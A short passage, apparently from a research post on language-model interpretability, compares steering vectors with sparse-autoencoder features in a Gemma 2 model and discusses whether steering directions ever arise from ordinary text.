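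Steering vectors and SAE features, both supposedly natural vectors for concepts, don't agree well with each other. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether an SAE would decompose steering vectors for 950 concepts in a Gemma 2 model into its own features for the same concepts. Across four steering methods and five layers, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. Because SAEs have flaws, the mismatch could come from either kind of vector.

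But a vector's steering well doesn't show that the model ever produces it on its own. One could check whether activations on ordinary text ever contain Hewitt's direction at the four strengths, and whether the four behaviors occur when they do. Following the work on weekdays, one could also measure how sensitive later layers are to small changes at each strength, since activations from real text tend to lie where this sensitivity is low. Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations.

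If Hewitt's vectors fail such tests, the tenets could still be a good approximation of what a model does with ordinary text. But the approximation might not hold for steering, which often adds vectors at strengths and in combinations that ordinary text may never produce.
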